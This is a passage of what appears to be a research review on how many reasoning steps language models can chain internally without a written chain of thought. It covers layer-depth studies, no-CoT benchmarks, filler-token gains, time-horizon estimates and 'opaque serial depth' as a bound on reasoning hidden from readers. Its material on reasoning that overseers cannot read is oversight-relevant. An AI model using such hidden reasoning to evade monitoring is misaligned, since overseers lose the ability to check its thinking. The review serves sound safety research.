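Csordás and colleagues calculated the score for 20 random problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition math problems, and for 20 questions at each number of hops in MQuAKE. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops in Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 8B or three Qwen 3 models. The researchers later added OLMo 2 models and still found no evidence that questions with more hops used more depth. They conclude that models process every problem with a fixed circuit and a fixed amount of computation.

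The MATH result is weaker evidence than it looks, because MATH includes full written solutions and the paper does not specify whether the "answer" in this test was the whole solution or only the final result. If it was the whole solution, a harder problem mostly has more written steps, and each token may still need only a few hidden steps.

If the models had to give only the final result, they probably could not solve most of the problems. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, found that Llama 3.1 8B solved 4.7% of MATH problems when it had to answer directly and 63.3% when it could write out its reasoning. The direct accuracy of Qwen 2.5 32B fell from 45.5% on problems with one step to 15.4% on those with seven or more, using the number of equations as a rough count of steps. Even on the easier problems in GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B, the main model in the depth-score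 test, scored only 39.1% with direct answers, compared with 96.1% with written reasoning (*To CoT or not to CoT?*, 2024). Csordás and colleagues do not report how many of their test problems the models got right, and testing a model on a chain of steps it can't complete doesn't show how deep into the layers the full chain would reach.

MQuAKE has a different problem because the depth score leaves out the computation most likely to contain the hops. Its answers are short, often just a name, and a model picks the first token of the name at the last position of the question, before any dividing point inside the answer. The score therefore mostly measures how the model finishes a name it has already begun. The extra hops may not lengthen the chain anyway. On questions from the same benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that the expected order of layers held on average for two hops but broke down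 as they added more.

The score would also barely change if a chain got slightly longer. Suppose the first 40 layers of an 80-layer model each have an importance of 1 and the other 40 each have 0.1, which gives a depth score of 24.1. MQuAKE questions have two to four hops, and if the two additional hops made layers 41 to 44 as important as the first 40, the score would rise only to 25.5. With 20 examples per level, ordinary variation between questions could easily hide that increase.

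### Erasing one token at a time

*Residual erasure* tests how many layers into the computation a model still needs each token of the prompt. Csordás and colleagues replaced the vector at one position, after one layer, with that layer's average vector over GSM8K problems. They then recorded the largest change in the output probabilities at any token of the answer. If erasing a token after layer 40 makes no difference, the model has already used what it needs from that position. A model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 − 5 step by step, for example, needs the 3 and the 4 first and the 5 last, so the 5 should matter until a later layer.

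On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens were equally important until about the middle layer, and erasing them after that had little effect. The researchers take this as a sign that the model does not build later steps on earlier results. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, although the second half of the layers again had little effect. Llama 3.1 70B behaved the same way. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but they did not use more for later steps than for earlier ones.

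Erasure shows when a model last reads a token, but the model may use that information much later. For example, it could copy all the numbers to the last position by the middle of the stack and do the calculation there. Many arithmetic problems also don't need a chain, since a model can add signed numbers in any order, as some of Lin and colleagues' networks did. The published results cover only one arithmetic problem and one two-hop question per model.

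Hu and colleagues compared tasks that differ much more in difficulty: HellaSwag, where a model picks a sensible ending for an everyday description; GSM8K; and AIME24, a high-school mathematics competition. For each task, they found the layer at which the cosine similarity turns positive. In the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B, which has 64 layers, this was layer 43 for HellaSwag, 46 for GSM8K and 43 for AIME24. They conclude that the model does not use more depth for harder problems. In all four instruction-tuned models, the similarity turned positive three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, but earlier on the much harder AIME problems than on GSM8K, so the difference probably has more to do with the type of text than with difficulty.

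### Family stories with one-word answers

Curth and colleagues criticise both studies for averaging over all the tokens of an answer, since many of those tokens are easy even when the problem is hard. They use family stories with one-word answers, generated by a program called CLUTRR. In a two-hop story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, so the answer for how Elizabeth is related to Michael should be "daughter". They generated 100 stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops and tested GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters.

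They first used the logit lens at the last token. In most of the smaller models, which answered poorly, accuracy and the total probability of family words began to rise at the same layer for every story length. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both measures began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. This fits the idea that longer chains take more layers. But a model may also give the answer a smaller lead when the story is long, and an answer with a smaller lead would reach the top at a later layer even if the model began computing it at the same layer.

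The second test was activation patching, which does not depend on decoding the answer. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", which also changed the correct answer. They then ran the changed story with a single vector restored from the original run, and calculated how much of the original prediction came back:

$$R = \max\left(0,\ \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}\right)$$

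$D$ is the logit of the originally predicted word minus the logit of the new one. If $D$ is 4 in the original run, −2 in the changed run and 1 after patching, then patching restores 3 of the 6 points lost, so the recovery is 50%.

Restoring the vector at the changed word works only until the information has spread to other positions, while restoring the one at the last token works only after the information has arrived there. If the first patch stops working around layer 10 and the second starts working around layer 25, the model passes the relation along and combines it with the others somewhere between those layers.

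In longer stories, the information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer, so pretrained models seem to start earlier on a long chain rather than finish later. In stories that originally had only brothers and sisters, the information also reached the last token earlier on average. In stories with a mix of relations, it left earlier but did not arrive earlier, so the stage in between took more layers.

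The mixed stories are better evidence than the sibling-only ones. A chain of siblings always leads to "brother" or "sister", and a single "father" or "mother" in the middle changes the answer to "uncle" or "aunt". A model could detect that word without following the chain, so the required depth may be much lower than the number of hops. Both versions also had at most 30 stories per setting, and they included any story in which the change altered the model's prediction, even if neither prediction was correct. Curth and colleagues describe their evidence for pretrained models as limited.

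Like the earlier studies, they also measured the size and direction of each layer's contribution, using these stories. The differences between short and long chains were small and varied between model families. So if these measures stay flat on harder problems, that is poor evidence that nothing changes inside the model.

### What changes after fine-tuning

Curth and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, giving feedback only on the answer word. They replaced the names with labels such as "Person1" so that the models could not memorise who was related to whom. In one version they used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights and trains small additions to them, here only in the attention sublayers. In the other they trained all the weights. Both kinds of model learned to solve new stories of the lengths used in training, but they differed in other ways:

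| | LoRA | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the correct answer appears | About the same for all lengths | Later for longer chains |
| Layers that combine relations | More for longer chains | More for longer chains, and many more overall |
| Accuracy on 11 to 15 hops | No loss | Worse than on shorter stories |
| GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text (14.2 before) | 14.5 | Over 1,000 |

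Patching showed that both kinds of model combined relations during the story, before they reached the question. Later family words picked up information about earlier relations. In the LoRA models, this began only after the first layers, which in a language model mostly assemble tokens into words. The models with all weights trained used every layer to combine relations, but they could no longer predict ordinary text. Curth and colleagues suggest that the need to process language limits how many layers a pretrained model can use for a chain.

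Training all the weights may have led to worse results on longer stories because a model that has learned to use its full depth for ten hops has no layers left for the extra hops in a fifteen-hop story. Overfitting is another possible cause, since these models were trained on the same 1,000 stories 20 times. The LoRA models handled the longer stories even though their answers appeared at about the same layer for every length, so solving a longer chain doesn't require reaching the answer at a later layer, at least in this task. However, the longest stories contain more sibling relations and may have other shortcuts, because the generator allows only three generations.

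### Training objective or architecture

Csordás and colleagues considered two reasons why pretrained models might not use more layers for harder problems. One is the training objective. A language model has to predict all of its training text, including questions that nobody could guess in advance, and it may use its later layers to get those uncertain probabilities right. The other is the architecture, because ordinary layers don't share weights. Csordás and colleagues argue that designs that reason in hidden states instead of text are fundamentally flawed if the objective is the cause, but may be the solution if the architecture is.

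To separate the two, they trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic problems from the DeepMind Math dataset. They compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, which applies the same group of layers repeatedly and chooses a few small subnetworks, called experts, for each token. They trained each design once to predict both questions and answers, and once to predict only the answers.

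In residual erasure tests on four problems, all the models trained from scratch used later layers for later steps of a calculation, unlike Llama. The pattern was stronger in MoEUT and in models that did not have to predict the questions. The standard transformer that predicted questions still made little use of the second half of its layers.

All the models did well on problems like those in training. On a test with longer chains of multiplication and division, their accuracies were:

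| Design | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Both designs did better when training did not require them to predict the questions, and MoEUT improved much more. With the usual objective, MoEUT was less accurate than the standard transformer, although it used more of its layers. So using more layers did not guarantee better answers, and sharing layers improved accuracy only with the changed objective. These findings are tentative because the researchers compared individual models and judged depth by eye from a few plots.

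Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic changed much less. After 10,000 steps, the later layers seemed to matter more, but only for the last one or two tokens before the answer. Training only on the answers made no difference. Curth and colleagues changed depth use much more when they trained all the weights, perhaps because they used smaller models and a learning rate ten times as high. A pretrained model can apparently learn to use its layers differently, but in their experiment it lost its general language ability.

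Other results make it unlikely that the architecture alone is responsible. Yao and colleagues' small standard transformers used later layers for each successive hop when their training required it. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* tried several hybrids of attention and recurrent layers, and none answered two-hop questions reliably. But those hybrids carry a memory from token to token, so they don't test the effect of repeating the same layers, as MoEUT does. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* reports that distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, can change how much reasoning depends on the deeper layers.

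### Deeper models of the same size

If models used extra layers for longer chains, a deep, narrow model should reason better than a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) tested whether depth helps models combine familiar words and sentence structures in new ways in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*. Deeper models generally did better, but most of the gain came from the first few layers, and on several tests it levelled off very quickly. Csordás and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as finding that depth does not help. Petty and colleagues recommend shallower, wider models in many cases because a transformer's response time grows roughly in proportion to its number of layers.

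Newer comparisons use larger models. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared a 36-layer model with a wider 9-layer one, each with 1.01 billion parameters outside the token embeddings. The deeper model was consistently better. But nine layers is very few for a model of this size, so the gains from adding layers could still level off early. The report did not establish where they stop.

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared models with 512 and 128 layers at a fixed size of 3 billion parameters. With the standard design, the deeper model did worse, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of training it. With a design that normalises the residual stream after each layer's output is added, the deeper model did better, especially on GSM8K and MMLU's exam questions. Similarly, making the *DepthBench* models deeper and narrower helped only when the researchers changed how the layers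 connect. When a standard model doesn't benefit from more layers, the cause may therefore be difficulty in training rather than a lack of problems that need the extra layers.

Deeper models' gains on reasoning tests don't establish that they carry out longer chains of hidden reasoning steps. Models usually write out their solutions to GSM8K problems, and a deeper model could make fewer mistakes at each written step by averaging over more layers.

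## How many steps current models chain without writing them out

Researchers can't examine the activations of most commercial models, but they can test how many steps these models can chain correctly when they must answer without writing out their reasoning. These no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) tests score only the final answer, so a correct answer to a five-hop question is indirect evidence that the model performed five serial steps.

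In 2024, even the best model scored below 10% on Yang and colleagues' two-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues found that frontier models did worse on two-hop questions without written reasoning than with it, though the gap seemed to be narrowing as models grew. Scores have since risen a lot.

### Chains of two, three and four facts

A test set from January 2026 links unrelated facts through whole numbers. Each question starts with a number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death, that leads to the next fact. One question is which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The model has to find that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. A three-hop question might go from a number to the US state that joined the Union in that position, and then to the state's flower.

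Few texts would mention Tesla's death together with radon, so a model is unlikely to have memorised a link between them. Each type of question has many possible answers, and always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. The questions also avoid phrases that work almost like names, such as "the 17th US president", which is such a common description of Andrew Johnson that a model may hardly need a lookup to connect the two.

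The model had to begin its reply with the answer, and any reasoning before it counted as an error. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the individual facts and got 96.8% of the full questions right when it could reason first, so nearly all of its failures came from having to combine facts at once. These are some of the no-CoT scores, with filler tokens for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
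|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Newer models were not always better, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by a bit less than half from two hops to three. It fell more sharply from three hops to four, ending below the 19% or so that another drop of the same proportion would have left. This could mean that a four-hop chain no longer fits into the forward pass. But many four-hop questions also depend on obscure facts, such as the day of the month on which the winner of a particular Oscar was born, so the extra hop may not be the only cause.

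Some models' scores depend heavily on how well known the facts are. When two-hop questions were limited to more familiar facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly, from 60% to 53%. The test therefore measures how readily a model recalls particular facts as well as how many lookups it can chain.

The Gemini figures are less certain still, because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. The test started the model's reply for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but Gemini could still have reasoned without the interface reporting it. This seems unlikely, since hidden reasoning should also have helped on the four-hop questions, and a limit of 20 output tokens left little room for it.

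### The same facts added up, or listed in the prompt

In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao asked on a prediction market whether language models would soon be able to combine facts without written reasoning. His harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube. A model can solve it like this:

1. Recall that Euler died at 76 and, at the same time, that a cube has six faces.
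2. Add 76 and 6 to get 82.
3. Recall that element 82 is lead.

The question takes four operations, but the first two lookups don't depend on each other, so three serial steps are enough. Gemini 3 Pro got this question right 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without them. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts. Gao's easier question stops at the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Both Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 answered it correctly every time.

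Larger sets of both kinds of question gave the same result:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two facts, then name the element with that number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that the difficulty comes from steps that depend on each other. The models can recall two facts and add them, and they can match atomic numbers to elements, but they lose most of their accuracy when the last lookup depends on the sum. The two question sets differ slightly, because the harder one leaves out questions that use atomic numbers in the sum. The last lookup may also fail for a reason other than depth. The model computes 82 internally and never reads it as a token, so the number may be in a form that the lookup can't use, like the bridge entities in Shi's experiments.

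Models also did better at adding several facts than at following the same number of hops, though by less than one might expect. When adding six facts, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time. The median total was 288, so the model can apparently retrieve most of the six facts at once.

Chains get much easier when the facts are in the prompt. Opus 4.5 received a table for each hop that listed every possible link, such as the winner of the physics Nobel Prize for each year. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, it answered two-hop and three-hop questions correctly every time and four-hop questions more than 75% of the time. When it had to recall the facts from memory, it did worse than Opus 4 even on two-hop questions.

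Opus 4.5 therefore has enough layers to follow two or three links in a table. As with the similar comparison in *ImplicitHop*, this doesn't settle why it does worse from memory, because a lookup in the weights may take more layers. The table test also requires no knowledge, only exact text matching, and the model can process all the rows in parallel.

### Gains from filler tokens and repeated questions

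*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two older commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on common question-answering and maths tests with filler tokens than when they answered directly. The paper left open whether larger models would benefit. Its own experiments showed that researchers can train a model to use filler on a narrow algorithmic task.

More recent models benefit without special training. In the test with chained facts, the filler was a count from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer:

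| Model and question | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4, two hops | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4, three hops | 5% | 7% |

Since filler tokens can't lengthen the chain of serial steps, the gains must come from more parallel work. Counting filler may be especially useful here, because it includes the numbers that link the facts. A model could look up radon at the position of "86" before it has computed Tesla's age. Once it has the age, it would only have to fetch the result from that position in the prompt instead of looking it up in its weights. No experiment has tested this, and it can't be the whole explanation, because repeating the question several times worked about as well as counting.

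Repeating the question might help for a different reason. In the first copy, the model processes each word without access to the words after it. In the second, every word can attend to the whole first copy, so the model can start working out the innermost fact earlier and use more positions to do it.

Similar gains appear on competition maths problems, mostly from contests for middle-school students. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them without filler or repetition, and 51% with either a count to 300 or five copies of the problem. The type of filler hardly mattered: a string of dots gave 50% and 300 words of placeholder Latin gave 51%. The effect doesn't seem to come from a hint in the instructions. Accuracy stayed at about 51% when the prompt described the numbers as "distractor tokens", and at about 50% when it didn't explain them.

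Repetition let the models that can use it well solve problems only roughly 1.3 times as long, and very long filler often lowered accuracy. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the first model to benefit measurably from repetition. These maths problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and the results don't show whether filler and repetition help with any other part of solving them.

Extra positions help GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on some tasks but not others. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a count to 500 raised its accuracy on competition maths problems by 12.4 percentage points, from 77.1%. The gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 3.7 points. A count to 10 lowered its accuracy on a numerical test of strategic scheming by 14.2 points.

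### Measuring hidden reasoning in human minutes

Hop counts apply only to questions built as chains. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues compared models on a wider range of tasks in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring difficulty by the time a person needs. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas such as maths, coding, general knowledge and sabotage detection. Prompts and output format restrictions kept the models from reasoning before they answered.

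Some benchmarks came with human solving times. For others, the researchers ran small trials with people or used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of human time, which amounts to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model solves a task that takes a person time $t$, and $b$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's *no-CoT time horizon* is $h$, the task length at which the chance is 50%.

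GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 373 days, with an interval from 167 to 691 days. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues say the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most progress since then has come from reasoning that models write out.

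A second measure of difficulty, which doesn't rely on how long humans take, is the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini model needed to solve each question. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens without writing out any reasoning itself, and this figure doubled about every 437 days. Because the two measures agree, it is less likely that errors in the human times created the trend.

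Neither measure counts serial steps. A person may take three minutes to add a long column of numbers, while a transformer can add many of them in parallel. The benchmarks also include factual recall questions, which a model can answer from memory even if they take a person a long time. However, reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately in training, so a test that requires it may understate what they can do. A longer horizon could therefore come from longer serial chains, more parallel work, better memory or greater ease with answering immediately.

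### GPT-6 Astra and the missing long tasks

The slow trend did not last. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated Astra's horizon on competition maths without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

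Memorisation is a common danger with maths problems. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 solves 80% to 90% of problems from several well-known sources, and its success has little to do with their difficulty, which suggests that it has memorised many of them. However, OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more tasks without reasoning than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numeric answer.

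*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ran Astra on 37 of the benchmarks from Ward and colleagues' suite. These are some of the no-CoT scores:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup chains of up to 10 hops | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (inferring a rule from examples) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
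| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra also had a different system prompt, which told it to give the answer as its first token without planning or checking. This prompt helped keep Astra from reasoning and could account for some of the difference between the models.

Astra may have achieved its perfect score on lookup chains without taking ten serial steps. In Sanford and colleagues' idealised construction, five layers are enough to follow ten hops when the links are in the prompt, because the model can merge the links in pairs. The score is therefore weak evidence of how much depth Astra uses.

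Astra's horizon is hard to estimate because it scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks. The 31 benchmarks with short answers have too few long tasks that it fails, so the fitted curve is nearly flat. The estimated horizon is 2.5 hours, with a 95% interval that starts at 13 minutes and has no meaningful upper bound. By the formula above, Astra would have an 80% chance of success on a task that takes a person one minute and a 33% chance on one that takes 32 hours. The 33% figure is very hard to believe for a model that answers immediately.

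To bring the curve down, the post adds ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumes that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate then falls to 18.7 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. The result depends on how many benchmarks the calculation adds and how long the shortest added tasks are:

| Imaginary benchmarks added | Median horizon if they start at 1 hour | Median horizon if they start at 32 hours |
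|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 3 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 10 | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 20 | 13 minutes | 28 minutes |

The post uses the number ten to balance the ten benchmarks that Astra had mastered, and the number has no basis in data. A reader objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail every two-hour task, and that a success rate of around 50% on new two-to-four-hour tasks would not be surprising. The reader preferred to conclude that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that it would probably be above 8 minutes if it had one. This reading seems safer. It is plausible that Astra would fail every task that takes days, but the shortest added tasks are no longer than some that it may already be able to solve.

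Two other calculations in the post need no imaginary tasks. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra has mastered gives a horizon of 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards Astra's best results. Fitting each benchmark separately gives usable estimates for 16 of them, from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in records of another model's actions. (The post puts the median of these at 2 to 3 minutes, but its own table gives about 4.)

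The spread is so wide that a single horizon is a poor guide to how long a chain Astra can follow. But even the low end of the main estimate is a large increase. Ward and colleagues had projected about 7 minutes by 2028.

### Nested questions

Subramani tested Astra's serial reasoning more directly with 24 prompts, many of them newly invented. Subramani had at first suspected that Astra's high maths scores came from training on the test problems, but memorised answers can't explain success on new questions. Each model answered every prompt at least 20 times, and the interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Astra never did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

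The most informative question comes in four versions. The longest asks for a chemical element and starts from Albert Einstein. A model has to go

1. from Einstein to his birthplace, Ulm,
2. from Ulm to the longest river that flows through it, the Danube,
3. from the Danube to the national capital farthest downstream, Belgrade,
4. from Belgrade to the inventor after whom its international airport is named,
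5. from the inventor's surname to the number of letters in it, and
6. from that number to the element with the same atomic number.

The other versions name Ulm, the Danube or Belgrade outright, so each is one step shorter than the last:

| Starting point | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |

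Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one hop needs a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at roughly two to three. Subramani notes that the hop labels in the published charts may be one too low.

A model might be able to skip most of this chain. Few international airports are named after inventors, so the words "inventor" and "airport" could be enough to suggest the right person without Einstein, Ulm or the Danube. But if Astra relied only on that shortcut, all four versions should be about equally easy. The fall from 100% to 20% suggests that the earlier steps matter, although a longer question could also be more confusing for other reasons.

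Astra's 20% on the longest version (4 of 20 attempts) may be no better than guessing. Most surnames have four to nine letters, which leaves about six likely elements, so a random choice among them would be right about one time in six. The attempts also all used the same question, so they don't show how well Astra would do on other six-step questions. Much of the drop could come from a single fact that Astra doesn't recall reliably.

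Besides chained lookups, the question tests counting the letters in a name, which is difficult in itself because models read text as tokens that often contain several letters. Another of Subramani's questions requires matching the first three letters of a grain's name to a physicist's first name. Astra always got it right and Sol never did, but the cause could be better spelling as well as longer chains.

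The order of the words makes nested questions harder. The prompt gives the last step first ("the element whose atomic number equals") and the starting point last. As in Chen and colleagues' theoretical task, a model can do little before it reaches the end, so Astra would have to compute most of the chain at the last few positions.

The results also show that a time horizon is a poor guide to how many steps a model can chain. Subramani estimates that, apart from the puzzles, the questions Astra sometimes misses would take people who know the facts less than two minutes. Astra's 30-minute horizon in maths therefore doesn't mean that it can do everything a person can do in half an hour, or even in two minutes. Subramani suspects that repeated layers could explain Astra's advance over Sol, but whether they do depends on details of Astra's architecture.

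### Long calculations in the prompt

LatentMathBench tests longer chains and requires no factual knowledge. Each problem gives starting values for variables such as $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, then a random series of assignments such as $b = b - d$ and $c = c\,//\,b$, where $//$ means division rounded down to a whole number. The model has to give the final value of one variable immediately. The steps appear in the order the model needs them, so it can work on the early ones while it reads. This may be why models manage far more steps here than in nested questions.

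In the first version of the benchmark, the calculations that Astra solved half the time were about four times as long as those for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as those for GPT-4. Its author then found that Astra could predict the result of some long, simple calculations without doing all the steps. This is possible because integer division can give the same result for different inputs. For example, $6\,//\,3$, $7\,//\,3$ and $8\,//\,3$ all equal 2, so a model can have an early value slightly wrong and still reach the right answer. After a few such steps, the result is likely to be one of a few small numbers, and a model can guess among them.

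The author therefore made two new versions from operations that don't narrow down the result in this way. One uses only swaps of values. The other uses addition, subtraction and exclusive or, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Every model did worse on these versions, which suggests that shortcuts had helped all of them. Astra still handled calculations about three times as long as those the other models could handle.

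Swaps are also an imperfect test of serial steps, because a model can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, as Li, Guo and Andreas found in small networks. The other version is probably the better test, because its operations are more complicated to combine in advance. But a threefold increase in length would correspond to a threefold increase in used depth only if the models worked through the steps one at a time, and we can't tell from the scores whether they did.

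Comparable results for the newest models are scarce. LatentMathBench could not test Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because Anthropic's systems blocked the requests as a possible attempt to copy or reverse-engineer the model. No-CoT scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra do not seem to be public yet. OpenAI has no current plans to offer a setting that turns off Astra's reasoning, so outside testers have to rely on prompts that tell the model to answer immediately.

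## Counting the longest possible hidden chain, with and without looped layers

Test scores show roughly which chains a model can follow, but not the longest chain its architecture permits. Researchers can estimate that limit, the available depth, from the design alone. For an ordinary transformer, they could count the layers. Layer counts are less useful for comparing different designs, because one model's layer may do much more than another's, and some models run the same layers repeatedly or pass hidden vectors from one step of generation to the next.

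### The longest path between readable points

Opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined in March 2026, measures depth in units much smaller than a layer. It treats the whole computation behind a response as one graph. Each node is a simple operation, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number, and each edge carries a result to a later operation. Writing 100 tokens takes 100 forward passes, so the graph contains 100 copies of the network, and each copy's output token feeds into the later ones.

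The next step is to decide which nodes people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens of the prompt and the output, including any chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable node to the next. Every forward pass of an ordinary transformer ends in a readable token, so no hidden path is longer than one pass.

The definition strictly refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a real network, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. The network's own operations form such a circuit. The algorithm works backwards from each readable node and stops when it reaches another one. At each operation, it takes the largest total among the inputs and adds the number of steps the operation takes. Most operations take one step. Adding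 up $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, because each round of adding in pairs halves how many numbers are left. A neuron that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the results and applies ReLU therefore takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.

### One layer of Gemma 3 1B

Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the most recent 512 tokens. The residual stream has 1,152 numbers per position, so a sum over it takes 11 steps. A sum over an attention head's 256 numbers takes 8, one over the MLP's 6,912 takes 13, and one over 512 tokens takes 9. The whole layer comes to 169 steps:

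| Operation | Steps |
|---|---|
| Normalise the input | 17 |
| Compute queries and keys | 12 |
| Normalise queries and keys | 14 |
| Encode positions and rescale | 3 |
| Compare queries with keys | 9 |
| Apply softmax over 512 tokens | 11 |
| Average the values | 10 |
| Combine the heads | 12 |
| Normalise and add to the residual stream | 18 |
| Normalise the MLP's input | 17 |
| Run the MLP | 28 |
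| Normalise and add to the residual stream | 18 |

The other four layers attend to the whole text and take 181 steps each at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Looking up the input token and scoring the vocabulary add 48 steps, for a total of 4,490. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 62 layers, takes 11,662 steps.

These steps are much smaller than steps of reasoning. Normalisation makes up 82 of the 169 steps, although it does little more than rescale vectors. If each lookup takes at least one layer, a model with a count of 4,490 can do at most 26 lookups in a row. The count depends only on the architecture, so it is the same whether the model follows a chain or uses a shortcut. It is an upper bound on the depth available and does not measure how much of that depth the model uses.

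The bound can also be loose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that does the count automatically, and its totals for the Gemma 3 models are about 28% higher than their count by hand. The program misses simplifications, such as treating the addition of a bias term as part of a sum the network already has to compute.

### A different unit and a stricter rule

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues changed both the unit and the rule for what counts as readable. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One gate can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, so it can multiply two activations by fixed weights, add the results and apply ReLU. They also pack pairs of 16-bit numbers together and run most of the normalisation in parallel with other operations. Their method reduces the count for the Gemma layer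 from 169 steps to 73, and for the whole model from 4,490 to 1,954.

Both totals are valid upper bounds, but they can't be compared with each other. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that developers who keep their architectures secret report their models' depth as a multiple of a known model's depth, counting both the same way.

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers per position and a text of $S$ tokens, they give this approximation:

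$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per position. For a text of 131,072 tokens, its depth is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the text's length would add only 80 steps, about 1%, whereas doubling the number of layers would double the total.

Under the new rule, a node counts as readable if it meets three conditions. The model must have learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images. Its possible outputs must be limited to tokens that got their meaning from that training. And developers must not have modified the model to use the tokens as a code for another kind of data. Unlike with ordinary layers, training can't send gradients back through the tokens.

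An ordinary chain of thought meets these conditions even if later training has made it garbled or misleading. Sheffield and colleagues chose the conditions this way so that a developer can work out the depth before training a model. As a result, a low depth does not guarantee readable reasoning.

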